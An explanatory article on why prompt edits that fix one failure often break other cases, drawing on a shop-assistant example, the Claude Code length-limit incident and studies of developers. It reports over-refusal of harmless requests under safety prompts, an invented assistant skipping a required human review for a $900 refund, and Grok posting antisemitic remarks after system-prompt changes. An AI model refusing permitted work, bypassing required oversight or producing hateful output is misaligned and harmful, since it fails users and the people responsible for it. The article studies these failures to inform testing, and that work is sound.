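# Prompt brittleness: why a fix for one failure often breaks other cases

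## What is a prompt fix, and what counts as breaking something else?

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Companies build products on these models, from coding tools to travel advisers, and steer them largely by writing instructions in ordinary language. When a product gives a bad answer, developers usually edit those instructions. Such an edit is a *fix*. It can correct the bad answer but spoil others that had been good. Developers call a run of fixes that each cause new failures *whack-a-mole*, after the fairground game in which a new mole pops up as soon as the player hits the last one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes teams that catch problems only after release, "where fixing one failure creates others".

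### One prompt for every customer

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the end. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before the answer begins: the developer's instructions, any worked examples, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The *system prompt* is the part the developer writes once and sends with every request.

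A sentence that a developer adds to the standing instructions because of one customer also goes into the prompt of every later customer. The model does not carry instructions over from one customer to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface developers use to reach Claude is stateless, so the developer's software sends the full conversation each time, with standing instructions in a separate field. A newer option, still in beta, lets the server hold a conversation for a few minutes so that the software doesn't have to resend it, but the answer still depends on the whole conversation.

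In an invented example, an online shop's support assistant handles refunds. Its system prompt tells the model to refund items within 30 days of delivery and to pass any refund above $100 to a human colleague. A customer returns from a long trip, opens a parcel 41 days after delivery and finds a smashed lamp. The assistant refuses a refund, citing the 30-day limit. The shop's managers would have paid, so the developer adds the line "Always refund items that arrive damaged." The assistant now refunds the lamp. But when another customer reports a scratch on a $900 sofa delivered last week, the assistant refunds the whole sum without involving a human. Under the old prompt, it had passed cases like that to a colleague.

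The sofa is an example of a *regression*, a case or behaviour that was right before a change and is wrong after it. The sofa and the lamp have little in common except that both arrived damaged, and the developer was thinking only about the lamp.

### Right by what standard?

To count regressions, we must first decide what a right answer is. A *requirement* is one checkable property that the output should have, such as "passes refunds above $100 to a human" or "states the amount". A reply can meet one requirement and miss another. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and explained why people overlook some of them. A reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad. A ban on suggesting dangerous activities may almost never apply, but a single breach is serious. Similarly, the shop's $100 rule doesn't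 apply in most conversations, but breaking it is expensive. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt, which researchers call underspecification, is a separate problem.

Developers check requirements repeatedly with an *evaluation suite*, a fixed collection of test cases with rules for grading the outputs. A *grader*, which can be code, another model or a person, applies the rules. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant handling a frustrated customer's refund. One grader checks the shop's records to see whether the refund went through, because an assistant can announce a refund that never happened. Another checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less, and a model judges whether the reply showed empathy.

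The grading rule also determines which regressions a test suite detects. A reply that no longer meets one requirement fails if every grader must pass, but it may still pass if the suite compares a weighted total score with a threshold, in which case the regression isn't counted.

### Seen, kept back and never imagined

The developer in the example rereads the assistant's replies to 30 old conversations after each edit. Those 30 are the *development set*, the examples that somebody looks at while writing or tuning the prompt. A careful developer sets other conversations aside and uses them only to check the result. These form a *held-out set*, but only as long as nobody edits the prompt in response to failures on them.

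*Overfitting* means improving on the development set without a matching improvement on new inputs. Suppose ten rounds of editing raise the score on the 30 development conversations from 21 to 29, but the pass rate on the held-out conversations doesn't change. The edits would not have made the prompt better at handling refunds in general.

A held-out set can't show how the assistant handles kinds of input that the set doesn't contain. If the development and held-out sets both come from last winter's tickets, and the buyer wrote every ticket, then neither set contains a message from someone who received the lamp as a present and has no order number. That message is an *off-distribution input*, a kind of input that the development set did not represent. The assistant might handle it well, but even a good held-out score gives the developer no evidence either way.

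### Fourteen fixed, six broken

The shop later builds a suite of 200 test cases and runs it on the prompt before and after an edit. The old prompt passes 160 cases and the new one 168, so the score rises from 80% to 84%. Lining up the two runs case by case gives more detail (the figures, like the shop, are invented):

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 154 | 6 | 160 |
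| **Old prompt fails** | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| **Total** | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The new prompt fixes 14 cases that used to fail and breaks 6 that used to pass, but the overall score shows only the net gain of 8 cases, or 4 percentage points. An edit that fixed 8 cases and broke none would produce the same score. So would an edit that fixed all 40 failures and broke 32 passing cases, although it would change the product much more. A developer can tell these edits apart only by comparing the individual results of both runs, which can't be recovered from the two percentages.

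Researchers who study model updates call the 6 newly broken cases *negative flips*, but they calculate the rate in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the subject, divides by all cases, which here gives 6 out of 200, or 3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases that were right before, which gives 6 out of 160, or 3.75%. The two rates are close in this table because the old prompt already passed 160 of the 200 cases. If it had passed only 40, the same 6 negative flips would give 3% by the first definition and 15% by the second.

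*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) counts fixes and breakages separately in this way on real data, though it studies repairs to formal specifications written by a model, such as a problem restated in logic, rather than edits to prompts. On one benchmark, FOLIO, a baseline repair method fixed 12.7% of all cases and broke 5.7%, which would look like a success from accuracy alone. On a harder benchmark, the same method fixed 4.1% and broke 7.3%, lowering accuracy. The paper's own method fixed about 13% on each benchmark and broke about 1%, so a repair method need not break as many cases as the baseline did, at least for specifications.

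A small net change can also result from many gains and losses that nearly cancel out. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to two versions of Meta's Llama model, ten times each. Accuracy was 1.6 points higher in the newer version, but while 11.0% of the questions had reliably improved, 10.3% had reliably got worse. These were small models, and the change was a new model rather than a new prompt, so the proportions may not carry over to a prompt edit, but its gains and losses can offset each other in the same way.

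This kind of table gives every case the same weight, so somebody has to read the 6 broken cases to see how serious they are. If the 14 fixed cases are replies that now sound friendlier, and one of the 6 broken ones is the $900 sofa, the shop may reasonably go back to the old prompt.

### Did the edit do it?

When a developer finds a bad reply after a fix, the edit may not be the cause. The developer can check by running the same input several times with the old prompt.

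If the sofa case passes every time with the old prompt and fails every time with the new one, the edit caused a regression. If, under both prompts, the assistant asks the gift recipient three times for an order number and then gives up, that failure existed before the edit. Nobody had seen it because nobody had yet sent such a message. It needs attention, but undoing the edit will not help. The 26 cases in the table that fail under both prompts are also old failures, but the shop knows about them.

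Both runs have to use the same version of the model. Providers update their models, sometimes silently, as Yang and colleagues note. A developer who compares today's replies with last month's may be seeing the effect of the provider's update rather than the prompt edit.

The same prompt can also produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next by chance, because the software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but Anthropic's *Glossary* warns developers that identical inputs may still produce different outputs.

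Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect and traced its cause. Horace He and colleagues sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different result, which can change the token the model picks when two are nearly equally probable. When the team replaced the relevant routines with ones that ignore batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The replacements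 were slower. On a separate test workload, the best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

Most developers who rent a model over the internet cannot make that replacement, and some can no longer set the temperature either. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can return an error when a request sets the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set it, and for that reason reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same task, writing test cases for 43 items. The overall success rate was near 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the items. A stable overall rate is therefore weak evidence that the results for individual cases are stable.

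*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation hardly matters when a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, but matters a good deal when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. For the shop, this would mean that most of the 200 cases pass or fail consistently, while a minority can change from one run to the next.

Cases that pass only some of the time can add regressions and repairs to the table even when the edit has no effect on them. If a case passes three times out of four with either prompt, and the developer runs it once with each, the chance that it passes with the old prompt and fails with the new one is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%. The chance of the reverse is the same. Sixteen such cases would on average add 3 to the "broken" cell and 3 to the "fixed" cell. Some of the shop's 6 regressions, and some of its 14 repairs, could be of this kind. A significance test can help judge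 whether 14 against 6 is more than luck, and repeated runs can help identify which of the 6 regressions are real.

Single runs also miss real changes. Cacioli compared one run per version at temperature zero with the ten-sample results. Of the 329 questions that the single runs marked as changed, 83 showed no reliable change. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A case that used to pass 95 times in 100 and now passes 60 times in 100 has clearly got worse, but it will still pass most single checks. So where outputs vary, "right before and wrong after" has to refer to how often a case passes.

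### Why developers have more to lose

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can reword the question and try again. Yang and colleagues describe such a prompt as typically one-off and successful once it yields one satisfactory response. It doesn't matter how the rewording would have affected other people's questions. A developer's prompt has to work for messages that nobody has written yet, and the developer isn't there to fix a bad answer. Yang and colleagues also observe that trial and error on a few examples exposes only "a narrow slice of possible behaviors".

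If the shop's 200 test cases mirrored its real traffic and all 6 breakages were genuine, an assistant that answers 10,000 messages a week would get about 300 of them wrong that it would have gotten right before the fix. The developer's 30 conversations might include one of these errors or none.

Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do, and these two measures fit the two situations well. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 75% of the time and the attempts are independent. A chatbot user who is willing to try three times has a 98% chance of seeing a good answer. If three customers each ask the shop's assistant that question once, the chance that all three get a good answer is 42%.

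## What happens in practice when teams patch prompts?

In March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code, its coding tool, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes. One was a short addition to the system prompt, meant to make a new model less wordy. The report gives the wording, the dates and the kind of test that revealed the damage, which is unusual detail for a prompt fix that went wrong.

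### A word limit in Claude Code

The new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this made it smarter on hard problems but also meant generating more tokens. Claude Code alternates between writing text and making *tool calls*, such as opening a file or running a test. The addition limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, but it made no exception to the instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words."

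Anthropic tested the new length limits in the system prompt for several weeks and saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran. It released them with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations along with *ablations*, in which it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limits on April 20.

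The wordiness was specific to Opus 4.7, but Anthropic also applied the fix to models that didn't have the problem. It lists Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 among the models that got worse. It has since added guidance to its development instructions that changes written for one model should go only to that model.

The 3% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of test cases or specify whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the old score. Outsiders can't tell how many tasks the limits broke and how many they improved. If the staff ran many evaluations, one might have dropped by chance, although a drop with two models makes that less likely. Anthropic says the limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't describe, so the same limits might do less harm in a different prompt.

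The length limits also explain little of what users had been complaining about since March, because they were live for only four days. The other two faults lasted longer, and Anthropic had fixed both before it added the limits. Neither was an edit to the instructions. On March 4, the company had lowered the default for *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, because long thinking sometimes made the tool appear frozen. Users preferred the slower, better answers, and the company restored the old default on April 7. On March 26, it released an update meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

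InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in the system prompt after April 20. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits in Anthropic's account, so Anthropic may well have removed the limits and left other requests for brevity in place.

The company has promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every future change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

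### Grok and the media

The damage from the length limits was small and its cause fairly clear. With Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users in public on the social network X, the damage was large and the cause was unclear.

In June 2025, Grok wrote that violence from right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, which summarises the newspaper's analysis. An update in May had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, xAI went further with a system prompt that told Grok to assume subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect views as long as it could substantiate them, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of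 a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the change to July 7, while the *Times* analysis puts it at July 6.

Soon afterwards Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI took it offline for a time and apologised. Some of Grok's other answers had moved to the right, which may have been what Musk wanted, but the posts about Hitler were a regression by xAI's own standard.

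xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. Its explanation, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports it, was that an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. On this account, somebody let an old line back in by accident. The *Times* analysis connects the posts with the instruction to be politically incorrect, which xAI had added on purpose.

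These explanations are compatible, since several lines may have worked together. xAI's revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect statements if Grok could back them with empirical evidence, which suggests that the original line about such statements was not enough by itself to cause the failure. But the revised prompt also told Grok to avoid engaging with users who were trying to provoke it, so more than one thing had changed. Separating the causes would require running the same conversations with each suspect line removed in turn, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's prompt. Neither xAI's explanation nor the newspaper's analysis, as The Decoder reports them, includes such a test.

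In a related test, *Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though its answers still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompt changed the political slant of Grok's answers, but weaker evidence about the Hitler posts, because the reporters asked survey questions, while Grok wrote those posts on X, surrounded by other people's posts.

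### One more rule

Both companies had the staff to investigate what went wrong. Research on how other people write prompts mostly studies small groups, and some of it involves models that are now very old. In these studies, people look at a bad answer, add an instruction, and look again, much as the online shop did.

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) followed ten people as they built a chatbot on GPT-3. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* profile of Qian Yang, one of the researchers. The participants had a tool that could show how their bot handled unexpected inputs, but they tried out ideas as they came, did not test systematically and wrote prompts that did not generalise. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, so its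 mistakes are mainly of historical interest, but people's habits may not have changed as quickly.

More experienced developers work in a similar way. In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 of them. The median participant had programmed for eight and a half years and had written ten prompts for use inside software. All of them learned how the model behaved by running the prompt and checking the output. They often responded to a problem by writing a new "rule", "guideline" or "mandate".

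Eight of the 20 developers described regressions, often after they added new requirements and the model seemed to ignore instructions it had followed before. One found that a model given several guidelines "would follow some and disregard others", especially if they overlapped or conflicted. Three other developers reported that trying to fix an error could introduce new ones. In total, 11 of the 20 brought up some form of the whack-a-mole pattern. This is not an estimate of how common it is among developers in general, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and a participant who didn't mention regressions may still have had them.

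Some of the developers' habits also make a regression harder to trace. One saved money by evaluating several small edits together, so a drop in the score could have come from any of them. Another, whose product used several linked prompts, said two changes that each worked well "could merge and become a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons". Anthropic's remark about the length limits and "other prompt changes" fits this experience.

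Interviews depend on what people remember. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, went through the files instead. They collected 1,262 changed prompts from 243 open-source Python projects, each with at least ten contributors and 50 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and sorted the edits by hand. Many prompts had changed in more than one way, which gave 1,463 edits in total:

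| Kind of edit | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a component, such as an instruction or example | 440 | 30.1% |
| Changing what an existing component means | 373 | 25.5% |
| Rephrasing without changing the meaning | 254 | 17.4% |
| Removing a component | 129 | 8.8% |
| Everything else, such as layout and spelling | 267 | 18.2% |

Additions outnumbered removals by more than three to one, so these prompts tended to grow. Not all of the growth came from repairs. The researchers used a language model to classify the updates that contained prompt edits, and it labeled about 60% as new features and 19% as bug fixes. These figures are rough because the best methods of this type are right only about half the time.

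Developers rarely recorded why they had edited a prompt. Of 931 update messages, 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those used vague phrases like "Tweak prompts". Only 62, about 7% of all the messages, gave any detail about the change or its purpose. A developer who later comes across a strange rule in the prompt can't easily tell whether deleting it would bring back an old failure.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study that directly tests whether rules its author added after AI coding agents made mistakes are still needed. The author picked five old failures, including an agent that relied on an outdated decision and one that estimated hours for jobs that took minutes. They reran each original task on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without it. If the failure doesn't recur without the fix, the rule may no longer be needed. However,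 three runs are few, and replaying the original task can't show how the rule affects other tasks.

One of the five fixes was an automatic check rather than a prompt edit. The agent had kept using em-dashes in cover letters although the prompt prohibited them, so the author added a check that blocks any letter containing one. Such a check leaves the agent's instructions for other tasks unchanged.

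Old text can also contradict new text. In Tafreshipour and colleagues' collection, one developer changed a prompt to ask for code in pieces of 150 lines instead of 400 but left the last sentence as "Generate the next 400 lines". Another prompt included an instruction that chapters should not be short, followed later by "Keep it short!" The researchers used a language model to search for such contradictions. It flagged 205 edits, and two of the researchers confirmed 15 of them. That is about 1% of the changed prompts, though the model may have missed others. Unless plain contradictions are much more common than this search suggests, they can't account for most regressions.

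### Checking by eye

To check whether these edits worked, Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to run the old and new prompts from 101 projects whose developers had documented a prompt change. They managed it for only 7, because many projects either had no tests for the parts that used a language model or filled in the prompt with data that existed only while the program was running. In 4 of the 7, the output changed as the developer had intended. In 2 it stayed the same, and in 1 it changed in a way that nobody had asked for. Seven projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the difficulty of running the other 94 suggests that an outsider, or a new member of the team, would often struggle to check an edit.

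The developers in the 2024 interviews tested their prompts, 13 of the 20 at least partly by reading the outputs and judging them. One tested a tool for summarising voice memos by talking to a phone for about ten minutes and checking whether the summary made sense. Nine ran automated tests over larger sets, and some used both methods. One developer tried three or four examples by hand, then moved on to between 50 and 100 cases, and felt more confident after the larger run. Another described feeling that they had made progress, then getting terrible results when they tried the prompt on different inputs.

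Some of the same researchers later studied what developers want to know when they change a prompt. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compiled 41 questions from interviews with 16 developers. They expanded the list to 50 questions after watching 8 graduate students edit prompts for their own projects, and then surveyed 50 people, including those students.

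One question in the survey was whether a change had unexpectedly made the prompt's behaviour worse. Of the people who rated it, 78% said it came up often or always, and 87% said help in answering it would be very or extremely useful. These percentages probably overstate the demand, because the survey showed the question only to people who had already called the broader task, understanding behaviour after a change, frequent or worth supporting. Everybody rated that broader task, and the corresponding figures were 69% and 76%.

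During the sessions, the students mostly compared outputs by hand. One switched back and forth between the old and new prompts' results, and another described the process as "a lot of manual comparison and eyeballing". Only two of the eight tried their edit on new inputs to check that the change was consistent.

Liang and colleagues also reviewed 72 tools, and updated the review in October 2026 to include OpenAI's and Anthropic's platforms. None of the tools helped developers identify which part of an edit had caused a difference in behaviour or judge how representative their test examples were, though both matter a good deal for regressions. Developers can identify the cause with ablations, as Anthropic did, but they have to set these up themselves.

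### The missing counts

Published counts of the cases one prompt edit fixed and broke are hard to find, perhaps because so much checking happens by eye. The studies of developers record whether people ran into regressions and what they did about them, but don't contain tables like the one for the shop's 200 test cases.

*Prompt Engineering Fails Quietly* (Alexander, June 2026) uses 40 test queries to compare four versions of a prompt that sorts questions by type. Alexander did this with a program that imitates the failures expected from each version, not with a language model. From the first version to the fourth, the overall score rises from 57.5% to 67.5%, but correct answers on questions with a negation, such as which products a warranty does *not* cover, fall from six out of six to two. These scores follow from Alexander's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often a model behaves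 this way.

The story behind the article is modest evidence. Alexander expanded a working prompt from six instructions to fourteen, tested it on a few cases and released it. Three weeks later, a support problem was traced to negated questions that the system now misclassified, although only the prompt had changed.

Automated tools could supply better figures on the cases that prompt edits break. *SEPO* (2026) describes a *prompt optimiser*, a program that proposes, tests and selects prompt edits. After each edit, the optimiser lists the training cases the edit newly broke and uses them to guide its next proposal.

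*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) examines systems that answer questions by looking up stored memories and that revise their own components over time. One revision rewrote the prompt that tells the model how to answer. The new version got 15 wrong out of the 139 questions that the previous version had answered correctly, or about 11%. It seems to have fixed 11 others, for a net loss of 4. The paper traces this edit because it had lowered the score, so 11% should not be taken as a typical rate.

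The new errors arose after retrieval, since the system retrieved exactly the same memories before and after the edit for all 139 questions. In 13 of the 15 broken cases, those memories included the one needed for the right answer. For example, when asked which outdoor gear company had probably signed an endorsement deal with a man called John, the model answered "Under Armour" with the old prompt but declined to answer with the new one, even though it had the same supporting memory.

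## Why does an instruction added for one case change the others?

In an ordinary program, the online shop's developer could put the new refund rule inside a condition so that it ran only for items that had arrived damaged. A prompt has no such condition, so the model computes every answer from text that includes "Always refund items that arrive damaged", even when the question is about opening hours.

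The model's output follows a probability distribution p(y | s, x), where y is the answer, s the system prompt and x the user's message. Because the distribution depends on s, changing s can change it for every x. The words "that arrive damaged" restrict the rule only to the extent that the model treats them as a restriction. The effect on other messages may still be small, because a capable model may almost ignore a rule that doesn't apply.

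### A small push in every conversation

Suppose false claims are costing the shop money, and the developer adds the line "Refuse refund claims that look fraudulent." Suppose also that this line pushes the assistant towards refusing by the same amount in every conversation, measured in *log-odds*. The odds of a refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 4.5. With invented starting points, the push has these effects:

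| Kind of claim | Chance of refusal before | Chance of refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| False | 30% | 66% |
| Honest, but with odd details | 10% | 33% |
| Honest and ordinary | 1% | 4% |

The chance of refusing an ordinary claim rises by only about 3 percentage points, but the shop receives far more ordinary claims than false ones. With the new line, the assistant refuses about 66 of 100 false claims instead of 30, and about 390 of 9,000 ordinary claims instead of 90. It stops about 36 more false claims but turns away about 300 more honest customers.

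Real instructions need not work this neatly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers some support for the arithmetic, but it comes from a different technique. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed set of numbers to the language model's internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt. In the paper's mathematical model, this shifts the log-odds by the same amount for any input. In its experiments, the share of answers that matched a chosen persona rose along the S-shaped curve that such a shift would produce. A sentence in a system prompt is different because the language model can take into account whether it applies.

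### Safety prompts and harmless requests

*Safety prompts*, which tell a model to refuse harmful requests, provide some of the clearest evidence that an instruction affects cases it wasn't written for. Researchers can run the same model with and without a safety prompt and compare how often it refuses harmless requests, a failure known as over-refusal.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, considered two explanations of how safety prompts work. A safety prompt might help a model recognise harmful requests, or it might just make the model more likely to refuse. They collected 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions of similar length and wording, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They tested eight small open models on these questions, first with no safety prompt and then with each of three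 safety prompts.

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Zheng and colleagues took the list at the last word of each input and reduced it to two dimensions to plot each question as a point. Without a safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused, and did not noticeably widen the gap between them. This supports the second explanation.

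The effect on the answers varied a lot between models. These are the results for five models given the safety prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2. Each figure is the percentage of questions that got the unwanted response when the researchers sampled 20 answers per question.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, without → with | Harmless questions refused, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 → 0 | 4 → 21 |
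| Code Llama Instruct | 4 → 1 | 6 → 20 |
| Orca 2 | 54 → 2 | 0 → 4 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | 27 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58 → 3 | 0 → 1 |

Llama 2 Chat did no better on these questions and refused many more harmless ones, while OpenChat became much safer and refused almost no additional harmless questions. The instruction could still have raised the odds of refusal by the same factor for every question. If a model starts with a one-in-100,000 chance of refusing a question about bridges, even a fortyfold increase in the odds would rarely show up in 20 samples. The harmless questions were also easy, because the researchers had removed any that GPT-3.5 refused. Refusals would probably have risen more on borderline requests.

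A prompt can, however, move different questions in different directions. Zheng and colleagues replaced the words of the safety prompt with numbers, which they trained to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. On a separate set of harmful requests, this reduced compliance from 10.3% to 1.4%, with no loss of general performance on the test they used. Developers who write prompts in ordinary words can't make such adjustments directly.

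The damage can also be concentrated in a few topics. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. A Mistral model fully or partly refused 1.6% of them without a system prompt and 18.8% with one that asked it to be safe. Refusals rose from zero to 48% for questions about private details of fictional characters, but stayed at zero for definitions and historical events. The researchers set the temperature to zero, where small changes in probability usually don't change the answer. So even if the prompt made refusal more likely by the same amount in every topic, refusals would have increased only where the model was already close to refusing. But the prompt may also have affected some topics more than others, and these counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

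The same trade-off appears in a newer model, Qwen 3.5 27B. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues wrote a long system prompt to make refusals more supportive, for example by referring people in crisis to helplines. It also tells the model to treat educational questions as ordinary and to use context to avoid reacting to harmless requests. They compared this prompt with "You are a helpful assistant" on the XSTest questions. With the long prompt, the model refused 78.5% of unsafe requests, up from 63.0%, but it also refused 24.0% of safe ones, up from 12.4%.

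Converted to log-odds, these increases are 0.76 and 0.80, so the shift is nearly uniform. Other results from the same study fit less well. Compared with no system prompt, the increases are 0.93 for unsafe requests and 0.73 for safe ones. On 403 unsafe requests from another test, the long prompt barely changed the compliance rate, which was 13.6%, compared with 13.2% under the short prompt. A constant shift is therefore a useful approximation for only some sets of requests.

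The supportive prompt also affected a task unrelated to refusing. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from 62.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the prompt left general ability intact.

An instruction that isn't about safety can also change how often models refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge whether texts were offensive and varied how firmly the instructions demanded an answer. The models tended to refuse more when the wording didn't force them to answer, with Llama 2 13B refusing about 74% of the time. The wording made little or no difference when the task was to decide whether one statement follows from another.

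When researchers compare different models, those that refuse more harmful requests do not always refuse more harmless ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, tested 32 models without system prompts and found that models that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal, which ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and compliance with harmful requests. The two studies covered mostly different models, and Cui and colleagues used especially hard harmless requests that several leading models had refused. Neither result shows what happens when a developer edits one model's prompt, but some models do well on both measures, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, which refused 0.80% of the harmless requests and complied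 with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

### Competition between rules

A new rule can also make a model worse at following other rules in the prompt, even unrelated ones. An experiment by Yang and colleagues measures this with their 60 requirements, 20 each for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. They took some from published prompts and had GPT-4o propose others, partly by looking for mistakes in smaller models' answers. They kept a requirement if at least one of three human reviewers considered it important.

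They then wrote prompts with 1, 5, 10 or 19 of a task's 20 requirements, rotating the requirements so that each appeared equally often. A script or another model checked each answer against the requirements. A person reviewed 1,095 of these checks and agreed with about 96% of them.

When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B met each one 79.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues later repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning, where the average fell from 95.0% to 78.5%.

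These figures are averages per requirement, so they don't fall merely because a longer list gives the model more chances to fail. Those extra chances do lower the share of answers that meet *every* requirement. If a model met each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time, independently of the others, only 78% of its answers would meet all 19, even with no competition between requirements. At 85.0%, only about 5% would.

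The losses were uneven, with about 37.5% of the requirements losing more than 5 percentage points. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81 points, and Llama's compliance with a request to mention the availability of transport fell by 64. Yang and colleagues saw no obvious conflict in these cases and attributed the losses to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. GPT-4o may also have dropped the analogies for lack of space. The requirements for explaining code include a 500-word limit, and analogies are easy to cut when an answer also has to cover dependencies, error handling and edge cases.

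Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, ruled out this kind of explanation by giving GPT-4o mini a task in which the rules can't interfere with each other's meaning. The model had to copy a text of meaningless word sequences while replacing certain words with others, and each rule specified one replacement. Across 642,430 replacements, accuracy still fell as the number of rules grew. The model could handle about 37 rules at 95% accuracy, or about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. This is good evidence that rules compete even when they don't conflict, though only for one small, old model on an artificial task.

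Newer models can handle far longer lists, at least of simple rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them, and the models tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that current models were still close to perfect at 500 words. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750.

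Including a word is an unusually simple instruction, and every word on the list applies to the task. In a real system prompt, many rules apply only sometimes, so the model also has to work out which ones apply. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) tested a setting closer to this in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*. They collected 3,200 entries from the instruction files that software projects give to coding agents, and had a model rewrite most of them as rules that a program could check. Most of these rules applied to only one kind of text, such as an email.

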